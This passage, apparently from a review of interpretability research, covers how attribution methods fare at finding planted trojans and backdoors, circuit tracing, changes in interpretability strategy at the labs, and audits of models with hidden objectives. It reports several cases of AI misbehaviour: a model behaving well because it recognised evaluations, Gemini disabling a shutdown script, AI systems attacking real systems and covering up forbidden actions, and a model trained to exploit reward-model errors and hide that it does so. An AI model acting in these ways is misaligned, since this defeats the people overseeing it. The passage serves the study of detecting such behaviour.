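- **Natural objects.** A fork that happens to be in the photograph makes it answer "cicada". This worked only 30.8% of the time, but it is closest to the kind of mistake that networks pick up by accident.

For each patch trojan, one training image in 3,000 carried the patch and a false label. The network's accuracy on normal photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

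Casper and colleagues tried 16 attribution methods on the patch trojans, including Integrated Gradients, LIME, DeepLIFT and several versions of SHAP. They pasted the patches into 100 photographs, computed the maps, and measured the pixel-by-pixel correlation between each map and the patch's true location. For comparison, they ran an edge detector on the same images. Most of the methods struggled to beat it. The plain gradient, LIME and three others did modestly better on average. The only method that beat it consistently was occlusion, which slides a blank square over the image and records how much the output changes.

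The methods had a large advantage in this test, as the paper concedes, because every image already contained the trigger. An auditor who has such an image, and can see that the network classifies a wallet with a smiley on it as a bullfrog, has mostly solved the problem. With only ordinary photographs, the auditor will get ordinary attribution maps, because the methods can't score a smiley that isn't in the picture.

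However, correlation is a harsh measure. The patches were 64 pixels wide in images 224 pixels wide. A map that marked a quarter of the patch and nothing else would have a correlation of only about 0.48, although anyone looking at it would immediately notice the smiley. Poor scores don't prove that the maps would be useless to someone who already had the right images.

### Benchmarks that disagree

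Three years earlier, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, had run a similar test with different measures and a more favourable result for some methods. They planted triggers in 36 models and tested seven attribution methods, drawing a box around the region each map highlighted. They measured how well this box overlapped with the true box around the trigger, and whether the network returned to the right answer when they replaced the pixels inside the drawn box with those of the original photograph.

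LIME was most often the best method at restoring the right answer, ranking first in 8 of the 18 models with a single trigger and 14 of the 18 with eight triggers. No method was best overall on overlap. A method can restore the right answer despite low overlap because a box that is much too large still removes the trigger. In one set of models, LIME restored the right answer for every image although its average overlap was only 0.18, where 1 is a perfect match.

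Occlusion, the winner in the later test, did very badly on some of these models. Here are the results for a grey square 60 pixels wide at a random position, almost the same size as the later patches:

| Network | Overlap, occlusion | Images restored, occlusion | Overlap, Guided Grad-CAM | Images restored, Guided Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.10 | 9% | 0.70 | 91% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.11 | 15% | 0.65 | 87% |
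| AlexNet | 0.23 | 55% | 0.57 | 69% |

Guided Grad-CAM, which failed the scrambling test, performed far better than the other methods. Part of the reason may be that a plain grey square has a sharp outline, which suits a method that behaves like an edge detector. Lin and colleagues did not run an edge detector for comparison. Casper and colleagues blurred the borders of their patches, which makes the outlines less sharp. Occlusion's results depend heavily on its settings. With squares 20 pixels wide at random positions, it restored 92% of images on ResNet-50. Lin and colleagues used the default settings throughout and acknowledged that others might work better.

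Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, criticised the earlier test for not guaranteeing that the trigger alone had changed the prediction. Their benchmark, BackX, uses half-transparent watermarks and invisible triggers. It replaces the highest-scoring pixels with clean ones, a few per cent at a time, and records how quickly the trojan stops working.

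In BackX, the gradient, closely related methods and the variants of Integrated Gradients generally did better than Grad-CAM. Surprisingly, making the trigger more visible did not make it easier to locate. These results can't be compared with the success of LIME and occlusion, because BackX leaves out both methods, along with SHAP. Yang and colleagues considered such methods unreliable and too computationally demanding.

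Small choices in how attribution methods are applied change their ranking. Gradient methods located triggers better when the experimenters ignored the signs of the scores, and Grad-CAM worked better when it explained the final probabilities rather than the logits. Differences in settings therefore probably cause part of the disagreement between benchmarks. An auditor who doesn't know what the trigger looks like can't choose the right settings in advance.

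### Synthesising the trigger

Attribution starts from an input and divides up the credit for the output. *Feature synthesis* starts from an output and looks for an input that produces it. To investigate why a network says "bullfrog", one can begin with a random patch $p$ and adjust it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[f_{\text{bullfrog}}(x \oplus p)\bigr]$$

where $x \oplus p$ is an ordinary photograph with the patch pasted in at random. The gradient of this quantity says how to change the patch. If training has tied smileys to bullfrogs, the search may drift towards a smiley although nobody has supplied one. This is why synthesis needs no images that contain the trigger. It does need the output to aim at, and in this experiment Casper and colleagues supplied the right class.

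They tested nine such methods, two of them new, with 1,000 participants, who each looked at synthesised images and tried to pick the true trigger from eight options. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. With the best method, people chose correctly 49% of the time, but no method helped them recognise the style trojans. Showing people the images from all nine methods together gave better results than any single method, though the difference was not statistically significant. Methods that visualised neurons inside the network did worse than those that visualised its output.

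Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis achieves more than attribution while needing less. This is fair about what each kind of tool needs, but the experiment does not show how much better one is than the other, because they scored the attribution maps by correlation and the synthesised images by people's answers.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition on the same benchmark in which entries improved on the 49%. The competition also included four trojans whose triggers the organisers kept secret: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries identified all four. Both compared the trojaned network with a clean one, which an auditor of a unique model may not have. The entries still failed to reveal style trojans.

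### Attribution inside the network

Some of the best evidence in favour of attribution comes from work that detects whether a network has a trojan at all. Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, did this with only clean images and no knowledge of the trigger. But they did not score pixels. They used Integrated Gradients and a simpler method to score the neurons in the network's second-last layer, in four steps:

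1. For every class, they found the neurons that contributed most towards that class on images of *other* classes. In a trojaned network, neurons that respond to the trigger also contribute to the trojan's target class on clean images.
2. They forced those neurons to very high values, a few at a time.
3. They watched the network's accuracy. In a trojaned network it collapsed after they had excited only a few neurons, while in a clean one it fell gradually.
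4. They trained a second network to tell the two kinds of curve apart, using hundreds of examples of each.

On simple digit classifiers, the detector reached an AUROC of about 0.95. It scored 0.89, 0.75 and 0.72 with Integrated Gradients on three collections of traffic-sign classifiers from a US government programme. The AUROC fell from 0.95 when the trigger affected images of every class to 0.55, which is close to guessing, when it affected only one class.

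The attribution formula succeeded here, but the result does little to support input attribution. The formula scored internal units rather than input features, which requires white-box access. The step from the second-last layer to the logits is also linear, and attributions are most informative for linear steps. Finally, attribution only identified candidate units, and the evidence of a trojan came from intervening on them.

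Intervention matters just as much in newer work on language models. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies a model with a trojan, a planted trigger that makes it switch to French. The paper warns that an internal feature can receive a high attribution because it helps to produce French words, even though changing the feature does not control the trojan.

### Planted words

Input attribution is more likely to find a planted fault in text, because the trigger may be a single word and a sentence has only a few dozen tokens to score. In *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in the training data of text classifiers. In the simplest case, a made-up token indicated the label. In harder cases, the label depended on a token together with its context, or on the order of two tokens. After confirming that the classifiers had learned the shortcut, the researchers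 checked whether the attribution methods ranked the planted tokens highest.

Some methods found the planted shortcuts, including in BERT, a transformer language model. But some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on the simplest shortcut. Results depended heavily on details such as how a method combines the many numbers in a word's gradient into a single score. No method was best for every model and dataset, so Bastings and colleagues recommend planting the kind of shortcut one is worried about and choosing the method that finds it.

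*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that attributions computed within certain attention heads shift towards the trigger word much more in trojaned models than in clean ones. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that Integrated Gradients also concentrates on a planted trigger word, but it treats attribution as only correlational and uses controlled interventions to establish the cause. All these experiments put the trigger in the text being explained, so they support using attribution to work out why a known bad output happened, but not to search for bad outputs that nobody has seen.

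### What people do with explanations

An attribution map's accuracy doesn't determine whether it helps or misleads people, so some researchers measure what users do with it. In an early study with encouraging results, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

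In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help users find a fault they don't already know about. They trained image classifiers to rely on artefacts such as a text tag, a stripe or a blurred background. The explanations, which included attribution maps, were ineffective when the user didn't know about the artefact, especially when it was hard to see. For example, blur affects the whole background, so a map that highlights the background doesn't reveal that the classifier relies on the blur. The maps also sometimes highlighted an artefact when the classifier didn't rely on it, which could lead an auditor to look for a fault that doesn't exist.

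Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to predict a model's outputs with and without explanations, which is a closer test of understanding the model. In one version of the task, people studied examples and then predicted the model's answers on new inputs. In the other, they saw an input and the model's answer, then predicted how it would answer if the input were changed in a specified way. This second task concerns counterfactual behaviour, the subject of the impossibility theorem.

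One study tested five kinds of explanation on film reviews and on a table of personal data used to predict income. It found clear evidence that only two of them helped people predict the model's output. LIME helped on the table but showed no clear benefit on text, and explanations based on similar examples helped when inputs were changed. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones had helped them, so an auditor's feeling that she understands a model is poor evidence that she does.

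Examples may help people more than attribution maps in other tasks too. Casper and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen in which attribution maps did worse than showing people relevant examples from the data.

### Stories about game-playing agents

The experiment that comes closest to testing goals involves agents that play Atari video games. Researchers had often used saliency maps to speculate about what such agents were trying to do. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. A good strategy is to open a tunnel at one side, so that the ball gets behind the wall and destroys many bricks by itself. Saliency maps of a trained agent highlight the area around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim for it.

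Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, turned explanations like this into predictions and tested them by changing the game. If the agent responds to tunnels, the map should highlight a tunnel wherever it is. When they mirrored the wall, moving the tunnel to the other side, the highlighting did not follow it. The highlighting seemed to depend on the location as well as the tunnel, and the agent had seen tunnels mainly in certain places.

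In another game, Amidar, the maps highlighted the score on the screen, as if the agent used it as a guide. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score, for example by fixing it at one value or varying it at random. These changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees, yet the maps remained similar. The display affected the agent's play, but the maps gave little indication of how much, or of what the agent would do when the display changed.

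They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. The design resembles moving the coin in CoinRun, and in both cases someone has to propose a hypothesis before testing it.

Planted triggers do not test whether an attribution method can reveal goals. A trigger ties one feature to one output, so a map that outlined the smiley perfectly would only explain why the network output "bullfrog" for that image. A model with a goal may pursue it through different outputs in response to different inputs, with no single feature always present. Casper and colleagues also note that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so they may be easier to find than faults that arise in ordinary training. An auditor therefore has little reason to trust a method that fails on trojans to detect a subtler aim, although Casper and colleagues caution that their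 benchmark alone is not strong evidence that a tool has no value.

None of these experiments tests for deception. A classifier that labels a wallet as a bullfrog isn't trying to deceive anyone, and although the experimenters knew where the trigger was, they didn't know what the network represented as true. A comparable test for deception would need a model known to represent one answer while giving another, and Smith and colleagues found that such examples are scarce.

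## Why safety research moved to model internals

Two years before the trojan detector that scored neurons instead of pixels, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) applied attribution to the hidden layers of an image classifier in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and explained why they preferred this to scoring the input. Three of them also helped write the 2020 article that launched the effort to reverse-engineer neural networks, so their reasons are good evidence of why safety research moved to model internals.

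### Reasons given at the time

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" criticized saliency maps for two reasons. First, it argued that pixels are poor units to score. A pixel's meaning depends on the pixels around it, its value changes with brightness and contrast even when the picture still shows the same thing, and it is far from a concept such as "labrador retriever". Second, a saliency map shows the scores for only one class at a time and gives the viewer no way to investigate why a region is bright.

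Their alternative kept the attribution formula and changed what it scored. In GoogLeNet, the classifier they studied, some units respond to floppy ears and others to snouts or fur. They scored a unit with activation $a$ for its contribution to an output $y$ as

$$a \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial a}$$

which is the unit's activation times the rate at which raising it raises the output. A viewer could then ask whether a floppy ear at some position had mattered to the answer "labrador retriever", rather than whether the colour of a pixel had. The same formula can score the units of one layer for their influence on a later layer.

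Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues knew that attribution was unreliable. They wondered whether the whole idea was "fundamentally flawed", since the inputs to a nonlinear function can interact, and the scores may then depend on the path from the baseline to the input. They answered that the step from one layer to the next is essentially linear, so the problem hardly arises there. This is sound, because attribution methods work best on linear functions. They also said, citing only their own experience, that attributions between high-level features near the output had been much more consistent than attributions to the input.

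Inside the network, the number of things to score became a new problem. GoogLeNet produces tens of thousands of neuron activations for a single image, too many for anyone to read. Adding them up by position hides which detectors were active, and adding them up by detector hides where in the image each one was active. Researchers used matrix factorisation, a standard technique, to sort the activations into a few groups, but they had to compute new groups for every image.

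The article explicitly discusses safety. People who train a model by rating its behaviour can miss a fault that does not show up during training. If they could see how the model reached its decisions, they might train it to make the right decisions "for the right reasons". The article warns that this could backfire, because a model trained to look good in the interface used to inspect it might learn to fool the people using that interface.

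Safety researchers turned to hidden layers because they thought pixels were the wrong thing to score and that the interesting part of a network lay between input and output. The proofs in the earlier sections came later and gave them a stronger reason. Bilodeau and colleagues published their impossibility theorem four years after the article, and even the scrambling test came out after it.

### From pictures to algorithms

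The aim became more ambitious in 2020. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) claimed that networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect these features, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. Olah and colleagues hoped to find algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between neurons. Such an algorithm would apply to every input, whereas an attribution explains one output.

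A post also titled *Zoom In*, which recommended the article to AI safety researchers, mentions Olah's belief that machine learning should be more like the natural sciences and seek understanding first. Elhage and colleagues extended this research to language models in 2021. In a passage quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), they compare it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped that this would explain known safety problems, uncover new ones, and perhaps anticipate problems in models not yet built.

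Input attribution and circuits research were less separate than later accounts suggest. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* divides the field into three threads: building models that are interpretable by design, explaining particular decisions, and explaining how a model solves a whole class of problems. Input attribution belongs to the second thread and circuits to the third. But the 2018 article used attribution throughout, and its interfaces explained particular decisions.

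*Open Problems* cites *Mechanistic?* (2024) by Saphra and Wiegreffe on the field's culture. *Mechanistic?* describes how a "mechanistic" community formed alongside an older one that was already studying language models. As a result, "mechanistic" can mean either that a researcher is making a causal claim about a model's internals or only that she belongs to the newer community. This helps explain why the two groups describe themselves so differently while sharing many techniques.

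### Activation patching

The most direct way to measure a hidden unit's influence is to change it and see what happens to the output. Activation patching does this with values taken from another run of the same model:

1. Run the model on "The capital of France is" and store its activations.
2. Run it on "The capital of Italy is", but replace one activation with the stored value from the first run.
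3. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".

If replacing the output of one attention head moves the answer most of the way, then that head carries much of the information about which country the prompt mentions. In symbols, let $m$ be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If $a_i$ is the activation in the second run and $a_i'$ the stored one, the effect of component $i$ is

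$$\Delta_i = m(\text{second run, with } a_i \text{ set to } a_i') - m(\text{second run})$$

The two XOR networks have the same outputs and the same Shapley values, but network A counts the ones in the input and network B compares the two inputs. An experimenter can look for this difference by running both networks on $(1, 0)$ and patching in hidden units from a run on $(1, 1)$. The table shows the results.

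| Hidden units patched | Hidden units of A | Output of A | Hidden units of B | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| First | 2, 0 | 2 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1, 1 | −1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The same patch affects the two networks differently, so patching can distinguish them although input attribution could not. But in the middle rows A outputs 2 and −1, which it never does without patching when its inputs are 0 or 1. Each patched value comes from a real run, but the combination of values may never occur in one, so patching can create off-distribution states inside the network, similar to the problem of off-distribution inputs.

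### Attribution patching

Patching takes a separate run for each component. A model with 1,000 attention heads needs 1,000 patched runs for one pair of prompts, and testing individual neurons would take far more. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient in the second run:

$$\Delta_i \approx (a_i' - a_i)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

This takes one ordinary run on each prompt and one backward pass to compute the gradients. The formula closely resembles those used for input attribution. It multiplies a gradient by the difference from a baseline, which here is the second run.

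The estimates are exact for the XOR networks because the output is a linear function of the hidden units. They are 1 and −2 for A, and −1 and 0 for B. Each pair adds up to −1, the change in output from patching both units. The old formula now gives the two algorithms different scores because it is applied to the hidden units, where they differ.

The gradient estimate of a patch's effect also has the weaknesses of gradients in input attribution. Suppose the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 1)$, and patching changes $a$ from 0 to 3. The output rises from 0 to 2, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues addressed this failure by averaging the gradient along a path, and the same remedy works here. The average gradient between 0 and 3 is ⅔, and ⅔ × 3 = 2. An investigator can also use the quick estimate to shortlist components and then patch them,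 but this misses components whose estimates are wrongly low.

### Attribution graphs and the capital of Texas

Patching can show that a component matters without showing what it represents. Many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. Some neurons in GoogLeNet, for example, respond to both cats and cars. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues dealt with this by building a "replacement model". They trained a second network to approximate a language model's multi-layer perceptrons, which contain its neurons, using features that are easier to interpret. Only a small share of these features are active on any one prompt.

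They then drew an attribution graph for each prompt. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features and the likely outputs. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ gets the score

$$a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection between them on this prompt. The researchers hold the model's attention pattern fixed, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. Attribution is then on the firm ground that the 2018 article claimed for neighbouring layers. The price is that a graph describes one prompt only.

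The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In its first example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, and "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Together, these features lead to "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to combine a two-step inference with a shortcut.

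A graph of a replacement model is only a hypothesis about the real model, so the researchers tested it by intervention. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a similar test on the prompt "the opposite of small is". After the researchers replaced the values representing "antonym" with values for "synonym", the model answered "little" instead of "large".

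Scores for the words of the prompt could not have revealed the Texas step. Suppose the probability of "Austin" is 0.9 for the full prompt, 0.1 if either "capital" or "Dallas" is missing, and 0 if both are. SHAP gives each word ½(0.1 − 0) + ½(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.45. A model that had memorised "Austin" as the response to those two words, and represented nothing about Texas, could have the same probabilities and would then get the same scores. Changing the prompt may not distinguish the two models either. If someone replaces "Dallas" with "Oakland", both may answer "Sacramento", one by way of California and the other from memory. Swapping the internal Texas feature does distinguish them, because the memorising model doesn't have one.

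### What the graphs leave out

These graphs leave much unexplained. In *Circuit Tracing*, the replacement model gave the same output as the original in only about half of cases. To make a graph match the original model on a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes, which stand for whatever the features failed to reproduce. An error node can strongly influence the answer, and nobody knows what it represents. The graph also does not explain why the model attended to "Dallas", because the attention pattern is fixed.

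The companion paper reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The published examples are mostly successes, so the method works less often than they suggest. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that even on short, simple prompts the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and that understanding the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words takes several hours of human work. An audit might involve thousands of conversations, each far longer than the question about Dallas.

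Some newer tools have a narrower aim than building a graph. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, reads out the concepts that a model represents at an intermediate layer. It uses Jacobians (tables of gradients) averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards groups of activations whose gradients are mostly noise and uses layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the older methods for scoring pixels. In their tests, this version revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, but they call the result preliminary.

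### The case against reverse engineering

In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay for more work on interpretability. He thought it could greatly improve people's ability to set bounds on the errors an AI system might make, and hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that this was probably the wrong approach.

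Hendrycks and Hiscott argue first from complexity. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by following each molecule, and psychologists do not explain behaviour neuron by neuron. A driver often can't say why she chose one parking space over another, because many small factors decided it. Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to assume that a network's reasoning is any easier to write down as steps that people can follow.

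Another argument is that any short explanation of an advanced model must be incomplete. The model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model could presumably have been far smaller. A short explanation has to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

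This is a strong argument against ever explaining a whole model, though a much weaker one against explaining part of a model, because many useful questions have short answers. The finding about Texas, for example, fits in a sentence. But an auditor who wants to show that a model has no hidden aim is making a claim about everything the model might do, and a summary that leaves out unusual cases could leave out the aim too.

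Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in a single task. When the format of the task changed slightly, the components did worse, so they were only part of the explanation. In another study, a neuron in the language model BERT appeared to have one clear meaning on one set of sentences and a different one on another set.

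Their list wrongly includes saliency maps as a failure of mechanistic interpretability. They argue that the maps barely changed when researchers scrambled a network's weights, but that was true of guided backpropagation, not of the gradient or Grad-CAM. Besides, the 2018 article was an attempt to improve on maps over pixels.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would still look inside the model. They recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. It works with patterns of activity across many neurons and adjusts them, for example to make a model more honest. This does not require anyone to identify circuits. But a pattern that summarises "honesty" across many neurons can miss unusual cases, so the argument from compression counts against this approach too.

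### DeepMind's change of strategy

Seven months later, in December 2025, some of the field's leading practitioners reached a partly similar conclusion. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. Neel Nanda, a co-author, thought the field's most ambitious version was "probably dead", according to a summary by Wiblin, who had interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

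The team was disappointed by its own progress and by that of others. It listed several obstacles, including the error that remains when researchers approximate activations with interpretable features. Another was self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for a disabled component, so patching can make an important component look unimportant. The team also noted that modern systems reason at length, use tools and choose words partly at random, which makes their computation harder to trace than the computation behind a single next word.

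The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and the experience had been especially discouraging. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as combinations of a few features. The team measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reproduced the activations, then realised it did not know what a given level of error meant in practice. Tests on actual tasks were more informative. The team had expected classifiers built on these features to handle unfamiliar inputs better, but for the most part they did not. The autoencoders were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

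Google DeepMind now recommends choosing a concrete task and trying the simplest methods first. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern associated with being evaluated from the model's activations, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. They had found the pattern by comparing a single pair of prompts, which worked at least as well as using sparse autoencoders and did not require understanding how the model recognised a test.

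In one of its own investigations, the team explained a model's behavior without needing access to its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal when it received notice that the machine would shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested confusion about which instruction took priority. When the team made clear in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The team concluded that white-box methods are not inherently more rigorous than black-box ones, since both can mislead.

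This was a behavioural experiment of the kind that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, and it succeeded partly because the model had written down its reasoning. The team did not use attribution scores for the words of the prompt, so the result is not evidence in favour of them. DeepMind argued that reverse engineering should continue as one approach among several and be judged by its results on real tasks.

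Some commenters on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thought this was too cautious. One objected that nobody could have planned Newton's or Darwin's discoveries by working out their practical effects in advance, and that demanding results within ten years steers people away from deep science. Another commenter, who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, thanked Nanda for publicly changing course and said the outcome was foreseeable.

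### Anthropic a year later

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). According to the update, the team's main aim had been to understand a network's mechanisms fully, by breaking it into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. The team now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding has proved difficult, while work on tools that translate activations into text, such as natural language autoencoders, has progressed faster.

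DeepMind had found that reading a model's written reasoning was surprisingly effective, but Lindsey reports growing concern that this will stop working, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the trend continues, investigations like the one into Gemini's shutdown behaviour will more often need access to activations.

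Some of the team's work also comes from incidents in which Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model represented when it acted and which parts of its situation influenced it. Input attribution can offer some evidence about those influences but very little about what the model represented. Anthropic already runs monitors based on model internals, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

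### Whether networks were legible all along

Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, became more ambitious as these teams scaled back their goals. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) argues that the field misread the evidence that had made networks look so tangled.

Superposition was the standard explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts. On this theory, a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons, so researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study anything. This was the main reason for training sparse autoencoders. In one influential example, which Cammarata and Olah found in 2019, an image network appeared to store a car feature among neurons for dogs. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination, and that he knows of no other example with the right structure.

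He retrained the image network that researchers had used in this early work, modernizing its architecture but keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, but he finds that 99% to 100% of those in the new version are. Language models also look easier to interpret than expected. In Qwen3-32B, his team estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main function and about 7% have two related ones, while 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

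Many of the apparently unrelated things a neuron responds to are connected by how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the combination arbitrary.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and admits that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper he wrote with others at the company Goodfire, also finds that neurons are sparsely active, predictable and easy to describe briefly. testingthewaters praises the work but points out that nobody outside the leading AI companies can tell whether it applies to models whose architecture is secret.

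Some support has come from outside Goodfire, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), based on research done in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in a Llama model adds the word "John" in response to both a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and one about the author of a Gospel (Saint John). Its output explains why it responds to both questions, which looks arbitrary from the inputs alone. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

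If these results hold up, one of the obstacles on DeepMind's list is smaller than the team thought, but researchers still have to work out how the parts combine. Even in XOR network A, where both hidden units are fully interpretable, someone has to work out that subtracting twice the second from the first gives XOR. A language model has far more neurons, and its computations are spread across them. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get even a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

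## Audits of language models with hidden behaviours

To test whether access to internals helps an auditor, experimenters plant a hidden behaviour in a model, much as others planted trojans in image classifiers, and don't tell the auditor what it is. They call such a model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. The auditor investigates with a given set of tools, and the experimenters compare her conclusions with what they planted.

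### A model that plays to its grader

Developers train language models partly with a reward model, a second network that scores replies roughly as human raters would. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model the hidden aim of exploiting the reward model's mistakes, then made it the target of a blind auditing game.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used a version of this model, describe how it acquired the aim. The model was first trained on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These included harmless biases, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and harmful ones, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

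Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the aim, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it.

The teams with access to the model's internals also had its training data, so the internals may not explain their success. Bricken and colleagues later replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on text that included the invented documents, and failed with one trained on text that did not. The SAE may therefore have worked partly as an indirect way of searching the training data.

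Even a perfectly accurate input attribution method would have been of little help here. If the model added chocolate to an omelette recipe, the word "recipe" in the prompt would probably get a high score, as would the symptoms in a medical question. Both attributions could be correct, but neither would point to reward models, because the model learned the connection between the two habits in training, and neither prompt contains it.

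### Finding the aim without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited this model with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate activations into text. They trained the NLA only on generic text, although it started as a copy of the audited model. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditing agent because it had no knowledge of the original game. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model had learned that its habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

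Agents with the NLA could do this without any training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply, and read descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases. SAEs trained on generic text did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connects them.

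The result depended on which layer the NLA was trained on. The output of an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned specific biases but not reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. NLAs also didn't help when the agent could search only the first-stage training text, because it found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents did worse when they also had the later training data, because they expected the fault to come from that data and mostly searched it.

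Another approach is to compare the model under audit with other models. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, train one shared set of features, the atlas, on several models. They then fit a linear map $D$ that predicts the new model's activations $h$ from the atlas features $z$, and keep whatever it fails to predict:

$$r = h - Dz$$

A second set of features, trained on $r$, should capture what is unique to the new model. Wu and Che planted three objectives in a Mistral model and a Qwen model, including promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. They retrained the rival methods only on Mistral, where the best matching feature ranked 12th with an ordinary SAE and 9th with a method that learns features for two models jointly.

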